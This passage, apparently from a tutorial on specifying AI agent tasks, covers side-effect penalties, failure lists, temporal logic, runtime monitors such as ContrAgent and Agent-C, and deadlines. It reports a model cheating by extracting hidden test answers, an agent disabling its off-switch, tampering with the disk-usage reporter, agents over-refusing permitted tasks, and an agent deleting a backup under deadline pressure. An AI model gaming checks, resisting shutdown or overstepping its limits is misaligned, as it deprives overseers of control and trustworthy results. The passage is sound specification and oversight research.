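Other researchers have tried to build this default into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They subtract a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a penalty based on the states that the agent has made harder or impossible to reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty compares the current state, c, with a baseline, b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

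$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; R(b; z) - R(c; z)\big)$$

Here N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every one of them, z.

Suppose the server has three yes-or-no features, and therefore eight possible states: whether the backup exists, whether an old temporary file exists and whether the database is running. If the agent stops the database, it can restart it and still reach all eight states, so the penalty is 0. If it destroys the backup, it can no longer reach the four states in which the backup exists, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it also deletes the temporary file and nothing can recreate it, only two states remain reachable and the penalty rises to 0.75. But deleting the temporary file alone also gives a penalty of 0.5, the same as destroying the backup, because the formula weights every state equally.

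Turner and colleagues measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue other objectives, an approach they call *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most it can expect to collect of auxiliary reward i, with later rewards counting for less, if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, R for the original reward and λ for the weight of the penalty, the new reward is

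$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The method penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. If it penalized only losses, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on helps it pursue other objectives. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds and found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent conservative, without it being told what counted as a side effect.

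Both methods depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, such an agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. It can collect a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it breaks. On `db-2`, an agent might free the space, collect its reward and fill the disk again.

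Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both of these incentives, but it can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent disables its off-switch before a scheduled shutdown. With their usual settings, the unscaled penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the agent compared staying on with being shut down. One solution is for the agent to simulate what would happen over several steps.

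Even with a good baseline, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for harm. The administrator doesn't want the agent to sacrifice the backup for any amount of disk space, so losing the backup has to be a failure state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ as the agent works, which limits how often bad outcomes occur over the long run. Such a limit would be more useful for failed database requests than for the only copy of a backup. A real server also has far too many states for anyone to calculate the sum in the relative reachability formula.

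### Checking for collateral damage

For agents that work through software, comparing the state before and after the run is more practical. AppWorld is a benchmark of 750 everyday tasks in simulated versions of nine apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), a program checks the final state of the database against several handwritten conditions. The tests also check for unexpected changes, which AppWorld's developers call collateral damage. Unlike τ-bench, which requires one exact final database, AppWorld allows different ways of completing a task.

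The published scores don't show how often agents cause such damage. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, a collection of results, lists pass rates of up to 73%. It records only a pass or fail for each task, so an agent that didn't finish gets the same mark as one that finished but damaged something else.

To check for damage on `db-2`, the administrator can extend the before-and-after check from the customer records to every file by recording checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a different checksum shows that the contents have changed. Other programs will also change files, so the script needs a record of which account made each change. Any change the agent made outside the permitted places is a failure.

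### When rule-breaking counts as success

The definition of failure can also change how capable an agent appears in a test. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

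METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. Excluding the cheating attempts didn't give a reliable estimate, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It also believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it is worth stating the rules clearly before a run as well as deciding how to score violations.

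On the server, an agent could lower the usage figure by changing the program that reports it. If the administrator doesn't list this as a failure, her records will show a success.

### The failure list for the disk

The administrator can now write the list:

> Whatever the disk usage, the run fails if any of these happens before the agent's access ends:
>
> - The backup is missing or damaged, or is somewhere the server wipes automatically.
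> - A customer record that existed at the start is missing.
> - An old log is no longer on `/data` and the archive has no verified copy.
> - The agent sends data to any machine other than the archive server.
> - More than one database request in 1,000 fails.
> - The agent changes the script that reads disk usage or the program that supplies the figure.
> - The agent changes anything other than the old logs, the archive and the largest directory.

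The last line is a permitted list, which includes the largest directory because the company needs nothing in it except the backup. This allows the agent to delete the directory, with a 10% chance of losing the backup. If the administrator isn't willing to take that risk, she can remove the directory from the list. The agent then has to rely on archiving, which has only a 50% chance of success in the first hour.

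### When the rules leave no way to succeed

Every rule excludes some runs, and together the rules may leave no permitted way to reach the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to make an omelette but must always be able to return to the starting state. It can't break eggs, so it can't make the omelette. Penalties can have a similar effect. When Turner and colleagues set λ above 1, the agent never ended a run by reaching the goal, because the penalty for ending it was larger than the reward.

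The conflict may be harder to see on the server. The goal requires `/data` to hold less than 700 GB. Suppose the customer records take up 400 GB and the backup 200 GB, and the company's lawyers want another 120 GB of logs to stay where they are. If the agent may not compress or move any of these protected files, `/data` will hold at least 720 GB. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the agent can't follow all of them and still meet the goal.

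An agent in this position should report that it is blocked, though the administrator could have found the problem by adding up the file sizes before she started the agent. For each rule, she should consider what loss it prevents and what useful work it rules out. A ban on all changes to `/data` would protect the backup, but the first line of her list already does that, and the ban would also stop the agent from archiving logs. In the 720 GB case, she will have to buy a larger disk, accept a higher threshold, or ask the lawyers whether some logs can go to the archive.

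## Combining conditions with "and", "or" and "not"

The administrator now has a goal and a list of seven failures. A run succeeds if the goal holds when the agent finishes and none of the failures happens before its access ends. With G for "the goal holds at the end", F₁ to F₇ for "this failure happens" and ∨ for "or", the condition is

$$G \;\wedge\; \neg\,(F_1 \vee F_2 \vee \dots \vee F_7)$$

An agent fails if it causes any one of the seven failures. If the list joined them with "and" instead of "or", the agent would fail only by causing all seven. For example, "do not lose the backup and the customer records", read literally, forbids only losing both, so a run that loses the backup alone would pass.

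### What "and" leaves open

"And" joins two conditions without fixing when each has to be true.

> The rule requires that usage is below 70% at some point and that the database is running at some point. The agent stops the database and moves its files away, which brings usage to 65%. It then moves them back and restarts the database, and usage returns to 92%.

Both conditions were true during the run, but never at the same time. The rule has the form ◇A ∧ ◇B, and the administrator wanted ◇(A ∧ B). *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses the first form as a quiz question about a red light and a green light.

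"And" doesn't fix the order of events either.

An agent is given the rule "Check the archived copy of a log, and delete the original." It deletes the original, then checks the copy and finds it damaged.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2019), in *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, give the example of a detective who must question two witnesses and arrest two suspects. If "and" joins all four tasks, she can do them in any of 24 orders. But she needs the witnesses' evidence before she arrests anyone, which leaves four orders. Ringstrom and Schrater express this requirement by joining each pair with "and", then putting the operator "next" between the pairs.

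For the logs, the administrator needs "B only after A", where A is the check and B the deletion:

$$(\neg B \;\mathcal{U}\; A)\;\vee\;\Box\,\neg B$$

The left half forbids deletion until the check. "Until" also requires the check to happen eventually, so the left half alone would fail an agent that neither checked nor deleted anything. The right half lets that agent pass. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same form for a refund that an agent may issue only after a policy check.

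The two actions also have to concern the same object. An agent that checks the copy of one log and then deletes another has done A before B, but it checked the wrong copy. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, therefore use rules that can compare details of the two actions. In their example, a shop's agent may look up an order only after identifying a customer, and only if that customer owns the order.

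Kamath and colleagues also warn that two "before" rules joined by "and" can require more than their author meant. Suppose the administrator wants the agent to measure and then copy a log before deleting it. She writes "copy before deleting" and "measure before copying", but the second rule applies to every copy the agent makes, including copies of logs it never deletes.

### Long lists of conditions

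Each added condition makes an "and" harder to satisfy. If an agent meets each of five independent conditions 95% of the time, it meets all five in 77% of its runs (0.95⁵). If ten independent failures each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

Conditions on a server are rarely independent, because one fault, such as a lost connection to the archive, can break several of them at once. The agent could meet all five conditions in as few as 75% of runs, if no two fail together, or as many as 95%, if they always fail together. The administrator can't work out the actual share from the figures for each condition, so she has to count the runs that meet all five.

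A long "and" also lets a trivial condition fail the whole task, just as a serious one would. Xiao and colleagues re-scored recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. When they checked only the final state of the database, Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, reliably completed 25–60% of the tasks over four attempts, depending on the type of business. When they also required the agent to obey the written policy, the figure fell to 0% for all three types. Most of the drop came from a rule against sending the customer text and using a tool in the same turn, which the model broke in 97–99% of the runs that had passed. Without that rule, the figure was 19–59%, so the 0% score alone would make the agent seem much more dangerous than it was.

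### "Or", "if" and "not"

An agent can satisfy an "or" by taking whichever branch costs it least.

An agent is given the rule "Bring usage below 70%, or report what is in the way." It reports that large files are in the way.

The administrator should join two outcomes with "or" only if she would be satisfied with the same one every time. In this case she wouldn't be, so the second branch must require the same evidence as a blocked outcome.

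"If X then Y" is also a kind of "or", because it is true whenever X is false or Y is true. The agent can therefore satisfy it by preventing X.

Suppose the rule is that if a customer's request fails, the agent reports it within five minutes. The agent closes the database to customers, so no requests arrive and none fails.

Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction, and a test before the run can reveal it. Preventing X is sometimes welcome, as when an agent satisfies "if the disk fills up, wake the engineer on call" by keeping the disk from filling up. But where X is part of normal business, the specification needs a separate condition that protects it. The administrator's list has this gap. It allows at most one failed database request in 1,000, and a database that receives no requests has no failures. The last line of her list, which limits what the agent may change, would catch the closed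 database here, but she should also count refused connections as failed requests.

Xiao and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting each rule, which they call a contract, into an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption can depend only on things the agent doesn't decide directly, such as the user's messages, tool results and its permissions. If the assumption fails, the contract gets a separate verdict, so nobody mistakes a rule that never applied for one the agent obeyed.

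The meaning of "not" depends on whether it applies to one moment or to the whole run.

Suppose an agent is given the rule "The archive must not be open to the public." The agent opens the archive for ten minutes to speed up the copying, then closes it.

Let P mean "the archive is public". The run passes if the administrator requires only ¬P at the end. It also passes ¬□P, which rules out only an archive that is public the whole time, but it fails □¬P, which requires the archive to be private at every moment. The administrator needs □¬P, because closing the archive doesn't recover anything a stranger has already downloaded.

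### Why adding scores is not "and"

Some conditions are expressed as scores. Suppose the administrator wants scores of at least 0.6 for clarity and 0.6 for accuracy on the report about why the disk filled up, and the agent has drafted two versions.

| Draft | Clarity | Accuracy | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

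Only the second draft meets both conditions, but the first has the higher sum because its extra clarity makes up for its poor accuracy. Multiplying the scores also ranks the first draft higher, by a small margin. (τ-bench can safely multiply its two scores because each is either 0 or 1.) Taking the minimum ranks the second draft higher, and the minimum reaches 0.6 exactly when both scores do.

By the same reasoning, the score for "or" is the maximum. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed or disk usage, extends this to time. A run's score for "always" is its lowest score at any moment, and its score for "eventually" is its highest.

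The minimum works only if the scores are on comparable scales. It also stays the same when any score but the lowest improves, so a third draft with 1.0 for clarity and 0.7 for accuracy would tie with the second. The administrator can use the minimum to decide which drafts are acceptable, then the sum to choose among them.

### When conditions conflict

In the 720 GB case, the agent cannot meet the 70% goal without moving or deleting something that a rule protects. It has at least three options:

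| Option | Backup | Protected logs moved | Disk usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | Intact | None | 72% |
| Archive some protected logs | Intact | 21 GB | 69.9% |
| Delete the backup | Lost | None | 52% |

A *lexicographic* order ranks options by the most important condition and uses each later condition only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If the administrator ranks the backup first, the lawyers' logs second and disk usage third, the best option is to leave everything in place. If she puts disk usage ahead of the logs, the agent should archive 21 GB. Deleting the backup is the worst option under both rankings, but it could be the best under a weighted sum if she gave free space enough weight.

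Andrea Censi and colleagues developed this idea for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule has a numerical score for how badly a run breaks it, so a car can cross a lane marking if that is the only way to avoid a pedestrian. The ranking may be partial, so designers don't have to order rules when they don't care about the order or can't agree on it.

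A ranking always leaves some option as the least bad. A car in traffic needs such an option, but the agent on the server can stop and report that it is blocked. The administrator should therefore keep her failure states out of the ranking, as conditions that no option may break, and rank only the conditions she is willing to give up. A strict ranking also lets tiny differences in the first priority override every lower priority. If the first priority is to minimize the risk to the backup, the agent will refuse any job that adds even a one-in-a-billion risk. She can avoid this by setting a limit and treating all risks below it as equal.

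The soft goals in PDDL3, Gerevini and Long's planning language, work differently. The person writing the problem names each preference and can set a penalty for violating it, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Because the penalties are added together, several minor preferences can outweigh a major one. For the penalties to act as a ranking of yes-or-no preferences, each has to exceed the sum of all the smaller ones. Penalties of 4, 2 and 1 do this for three preferences, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1.

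Software can find some conflicts before the run. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, tests whether all its contracts can apply and be satisfied together. If they can't, it looks for the smallest groups that clash, such as a rule that allows at most five uses of a tool and another that requires more than seven. For requirements about measured quantities over time, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient checking as an important open problem. No such check would find the 720 GB conflict from the rules alone, because it depends on file sizes.

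### From a rule to an automaton

To enforce a rule during a run, software has to keep track of what has happened so far, but only as far as it matters to the rule. It can do this with a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as events occur. These states are separate from the server's states.

In the rule "A, then B, never C", A could be checking the copy of a log, B deleting the original and C changing the backup. The wording is ambiguous about whether B may also happen before A, so the administrator has to decide this before building the automaton. In this case, the agent must not delete the original before checking the copy.

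The next step is to list what the automaton has to remember. Initially it is waiting for A. Once A has happened, it is waiting for B, and once B has happened, the work is done. It also needs a state for runs that have broken the rule. That makes four states, and the remaining step is to decide where each event leads from each state:

| Current state | A: copy checked | B: original deleted | C: backup changed | Anything else |
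|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | Waiting for B | Failed | Failed | Waiting for A |
| Waiting for B | Waiting for B | Done | Failed | Waiting for B |
| Done | Done | Done | Failed | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

If one command causes both C and another event, column C applies. A run satisfies the rule if it ends in "Done". An agent that lists the files, checks the copy and deletes the original goes from "Waiting for A" to "Waiting for B" to "Done". An agent that deletes the original first goes straight to "Failed" and stays there. If a run ends in "Waiting for B", the agent has not succeeded but has done nothing forbidden, so the administrator can let it continue.

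Looking up the next state takes the same time however long the run has lasted, but the number of states can grow quickly. An automaton that records which of three tasks are done, in any order, needs 2³ = 8 states, and one for ten tasks needs 1,024. Designers of training rewards use similar tables that award points for each step towards "Done".

### Enforcing the order of tool calls

ContrAgent applies this method to an agent's tool calls (requests to run a command or use other software). It writes each contract in temporal logic for runs that end, using basic conditions that a program can test, such as "the agent calls this tool" or "the agent has called it at most twice". Each formula corresponds to an automaton, but ContrAgent saves work by storing the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied instead of building the whole automaton. For the log rule, the remaining part is "A, then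 B, never C" at the start and "B, never C" after the check.

Before each call runs, ContrAgent checks whether it would make the formula permanently false. If so, ContrAgent blocks the call and gives the agent the reason, for example that it must check the policy first. No single call can permanently break a rule such as "send a confirmation after each refund", because the agent could still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of any unfinished duties at the end and fails the run if they remain undone.

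Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some requests and forbid others. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
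| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

When the agent had the procedure only in its prompt, it refused too often as the procedure got longer. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with the fewest constraints but 18% of those with ten or more. With ContrAgent, it completed at least 77% at every length. On a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

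These results depend on how well the contracts cover the procedures. Xiao and colleagues applied the SOPBench contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from other models and caught about 75% of them. They attribute the misses mainly to missing contracts. A rule about tool calls also can't stop harm that involves no tool call, which accounted for 82% of the attacks ContrAgent missed in a test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and other data. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work, so an independent test would be useful.

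Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, does the same job without an automaton. It accepts rules such as "before this call, that call must have happened". Agent-C translates the rules and the run so far into first-order logic, which can refer to particular objects and to the times of events. It then adds the proposed call and uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule. If none could, the model has to produce a different call.

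On τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 93% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 92% to 100% for GPT-5. The share that both followed the policy and completed the task rose from 77% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71% to 74% for GPT-5. It rose more for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 26% to 53%. Agent-C blocks every call that would break its rules, so full compliance follows from its design, and the completion rates are more informative. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 44% despite full compliance, because blocking a wrong action does not ensure that the model finds the right one.

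Blocking a call can also come too late. For example, an agent might move a log to a place it can't read, then have to check the copy before deleting anything else. Each block is correct, but the agent is stuck. SOTERIA, from He and colleagues, reduces this risk by having the agent write a plan first. A program checks that the plan obeys every rule and cannot reach a point where no step is possible. If a call is blocked, the agent can look for another route in the plan. On 207 tasks with four models, every run obeyed the rules, compared with at most 93% of runs with other methods, and the task completion rate was 5 to 44 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

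### How well people read the formulas

A program enforces a formula exactly, including any mistakes, so somebody has to be able to tell whether the formula is right. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study this after a research talk in which a roboticist introduced temporal logic with a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed. They used answers from 90 students to find promising questions, then gave versions of them to three more groups. The participants translated short English sentences into formulas and formulas into English.

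| Participants | Wrong from English to formula | Wrong from formula to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, even though the sentences were about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". Without it, "if the original is gone, a checked copy exists" applies only to the first moment of the run, when the original is still there, so the rule is satisfied whatever happens later. Many participants also forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen. Half of the 57 students made this mistake when translating into English, and so did nine of the 11. Some participants assumed that a light would stay as it was unless the formula mentioned it, and people tend to assume the same about goals.

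People also misread "x until y" to mean that x has to stop when y begins. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on using such misconceptions to teach the logic, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) set out the two readings side by side. If the administrator requires the database to be read-only until the copy is complete, the agent is still allowed to leave it read-only forever. To rule that out, she has to add that the database becomes writable again.

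Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a task closer to the administrator's job of deciding whether a specification is good enough. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, presented as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. The blue team had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into the red team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or whether some plans that met it could lose. They earned money for each right answer.

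The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time. The participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let the blue team lose, which a reviewer most needs to catch. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but the English and the decision trees made no significant difference. The participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

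Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgment with active learning, in which learners work through the material themselves. The title of their paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, suggests that this did not solve the problem. The administrator will therefore learn more from looking at runs the formula accepts and runs it rejects than from rereading the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect that some of their participants would have avoided mistakes if asked for one run of each kind.

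### Patterns and translation

Most authors don't need to invent formulas. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett collected 555 specifications and found that 92% fitted a small set of patterns. Four of the patterns cover much of the disk task:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never sends data to any machine other than the archive server. |
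| Existence | The agent reads the disk usage at least once. |
| Precedence | The agent deletes a log only after checking its copy. |
| Response | Whenever copying stops halfway, the agent removes the partial copy. |

Each pattern comes with a scope, such as the whole run or the period between two events, and with a formula that experts have worked out, so the author only has to fill in the conditions. NASA's FRET, a tool for writing requirements, works similarly. The user writes a sentence in restricted English, with set places for the scope, condition, component, timing and required response, and FRET produces the formula.

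A language model can also translate ordinary English, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that such translations need accurate human supervision. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop's policy. It added some unnecessary checks, but an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of the shop tasks with either these rules or the handwritten ones. This test covered only one policy and one agent, too few to show how often a translation leaves out a rule.

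ContrAgent limits the model's freedom by having it fill in templates from a fixed list of conditions, then translates each formula back into English for a person to review. This helps the reviewer catch a wrong formula, but a rule the model missed has no formula to translate. He et al. look for such gaps by going through the policy clause by clause. They check that at least one formula covers each rule about a change to the system, provided the record of tool calls can show whether the agent obeyed the rule, and they write any missing formulas by hand. For the disk task, the administrator would go through her seven failures in the same way. The line about database requests needs two formulas, one to limit the failure rate and one to keep the database open to customers.

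## Setting the deadline

The administrator's specification covers what the agent must achieve and what it must not damage, but not when it has to finish. Suppose a data import starts at 06:00 and needs the space, so she adds "by 06:00". A run can now fail by being late, and the agent has a new reason to risk damaging the backup.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of condition on runs. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the pair its exact form. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that stops repeats its last state forever, and a property P as the set of runs that have it. With σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation,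 the definitions are

$$\text{safety:}\quad \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

$$\text{liveness:}\quad \forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Once a run violates a safety property, such as "the backup is never lost", nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Finding the backup directory empty is enough to show that this property has been violated. A liveness property, such as "disk usage eventually falls below 70%", can still be satisfied no matter what has happened so far. Even after 1,000 failed attempts to archive the logs, the next one might work, so no record of the run can prove that the agent has failed.

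Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For the reach-avoid task, ¬F 𝒰 G, the safety part is that no failure comes before the goal, and the liveness part is that the agent eventually reaches the goal. Adding a deadline makes it possible to refute the second part by observation. For example, a reading of 92% at 06:00 refutes "below 70% by 06:00".

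Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that a promise with a time limit is much like a safety property because time advances on its own. He therefore defines safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. That condition can fail if the administrator measures the limit in something other than time. For example, if the limit is 20 turns and the agent's fifth command hangs, the agent never reaches the 20th turn.

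Safety rules also need an end time, because a finite run can show that "the backup is never lost" is false but can't show that it is true. The administrator's list already has an end time. It applies until the agent's access ends, when she can check it and close the task.

### What an agent can learn with a guarantee

A time limit also affects what an agent can learn by trial and error. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study when an algorithm can be guaranteed to learn a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, in an unknown environment. The goal is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. The amount of practice may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove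 that an algorithm can meet this standard if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true.

Their explanation uses two imaginary environments. In each, the agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p at each step, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until something happens, the agent can only guess, and in N steps of practice the chance that anything happens is at most

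$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is one in a million, the agent learns something from 1,000 steps of practice only 0.1% of the time. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of practice steps N, some smaller p makes it just as hard. A wrong guess is also as bad as possible, because with unlimited time the right action is certain to reach the goal and the wrong one never does.

With a deadline of 100 steps, if p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds at most 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If p is large enough to matter within 100 steps, the agent will discover it with a reasonable amount of practice.

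This result concerns guarantees in the worst possible environment. On the server, where archiving works half the time, an agent would soon learn that it works, with or without a deadline. Yang and colleagues also note that researchers can get around the limit by assuming something about the environment, accepting an estimate that may be uninformative, or replacing the objective with a similar one that is easier to learn. For an administrator instructing an agent that somebody else has trained, the main benefit of a deadline is still that she can tell when a run has failed.

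### The last-hour gamble

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a fixed deadline in terms of utility, a number for how good a run is. A task has a fixed deadline at time t if an action that ends the task has the same utility whenever the agent takes it before t, and nothing the agent does after t affects the utility. They argue that a deadline is mainly a constraint on the utility function rather than part of the environment. For example, nothing on the server has to change at 06:00, but freeing the space after that is worth nothing.

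Under this definition, the agent gains nothing by finishing early and is not penalized for damage it causes after the deadline. The administrator should therefore apply the 06:00 deadline only to the goal and keep the failure list in force afterward.

The definition also doesn't specify how bad missing the deadline is compared with other failures. If the agent only maximises its chance of reaching the goal in time without a failure, it deletes the largest directory when one hour is left, because deleting has better odds than archiving. With two hours left, it can archive first and delete only if that fails. Its chance of success is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, which is better than deleting at once. The same reasoning applies to any longer deadline, so the agent keeps trying to archive until the last hour, then deletes if archiving has failed.

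| Deadline | Success with the gamble | Backup lost | Success with archiving only | Out of time, backup intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 95% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 97.5% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 hours | 98.75% | 1.25% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

The agent that gambles never runs out of time, because every run that would have ended late ends instead in either success or a lost backup. It gambles because lateness and failure score the same, even though the administrator can start again after a late run but not after losing the backup. Penalties, constraints, or taking the directory off the permitted list can remove the incentive.

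A longer deadline raises the chance of success and lowers the chance of loss. With no deadline, an agent that only archives always succeeds eventually, after two hours on average. But runs have no maximum length, and about one in 1,000 is still unfinished after ten hours.

The administrator can use the same arithmetic to decide when to start. Seven hourly attempts at archiving have a 99.2% chance of success, so for an import at 06:00 she should start the agent at 23:00.

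She should also check that the deadline is real. Without the import, if ordinary use adds one percentage point a day, a disk that is 92% full has eight days left. A deadline of "within the hour" would then put the backup at risk for no benefit.

### Hard, soft and uncertain deadlines

A hard deadline suits the import, which fails if the space isn't there. In other tasks, a late result is still useful, but less so with each hour of delay. Russell and Subramanian call this a fixed time cost, where utility falls by a constant c for each unit of time, and give the example of keeping a taxi waiting.

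On the disk task, suppose success is worth 1, losing the backup is worth 0, and each hour taken subtracts a penalty of c. Archiving until it works takes two hours on average, so it is worth 1 − 2c. Deleting at once is worth 0.9 − c. The agent therefore prefers archiving as long as c is less than 0.1. Each failed attempt leaves it with the same choice, so there is no last hour in which it would switch to deleting. If c is greater than 0.1, the agent deletes in the first hour and loses the backup in 10% of runs, which is worse than under a hard deadline of two hours or more. A soft deadline is therefore safe only if the administrator sets a small penalty for delay. Russell and Subramanian add that no real task has a strictly fixed penalty for time, because utility can't fall forever. In this case, the penalty would change abruptly when the disk was full.

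"As soon as possible" is another kind of request. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, note that signal temporal logic can't express it, so they build it into the training reward. Until the agent meets the specification, its reward depends on how close it is. Afterwards it receives a much larger constant reward, so finishing sooner increases the total. Their agents found fast enough routes in up to 97% of test cases. In the server example, asking only for speed would favour deletion.

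However, signal temporal logic can express a *window* by giving "until" an interval that starts later than the run does. An agent that frees the space at midnight meets a window from 05:00 to 06:00 only if the space is still free during that window. The import needs the space to be free *at* 06:00, which is stricter because ordinary use can push disk usage back over 70% after the agent finishes.

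Sometimes nobody knows the deadline, for instance because the import starts whenever the data arrives. Russell and Subramanian call this a stochastic deadline, which has a probability for each possible time. In some tasks the agent gets a signal when the deadline arrives and can still respond, but in others it gets no signal, so if it keeps working it might finish too late.

Their worked example has three procedures for choosing an action. The fastest takes two seconds and gives a result of quality 0.2, the next takes five seconds and gives 0.5, and the slowest takes seven seconds and gives 0.7. If the agent knows the deadline is ten seconds away, it should run only the slowest and get 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in those ten seconds, running the slowest alone gives only 0.21 on average, because it usually isn't finished in time. Running all three in order of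 speed gives 0.25. Similarly, if the administrator may ask at any time for the report on why the disk filled up, the agent should write a short, correct version before it starts on a thorough one.

### Which clock to use

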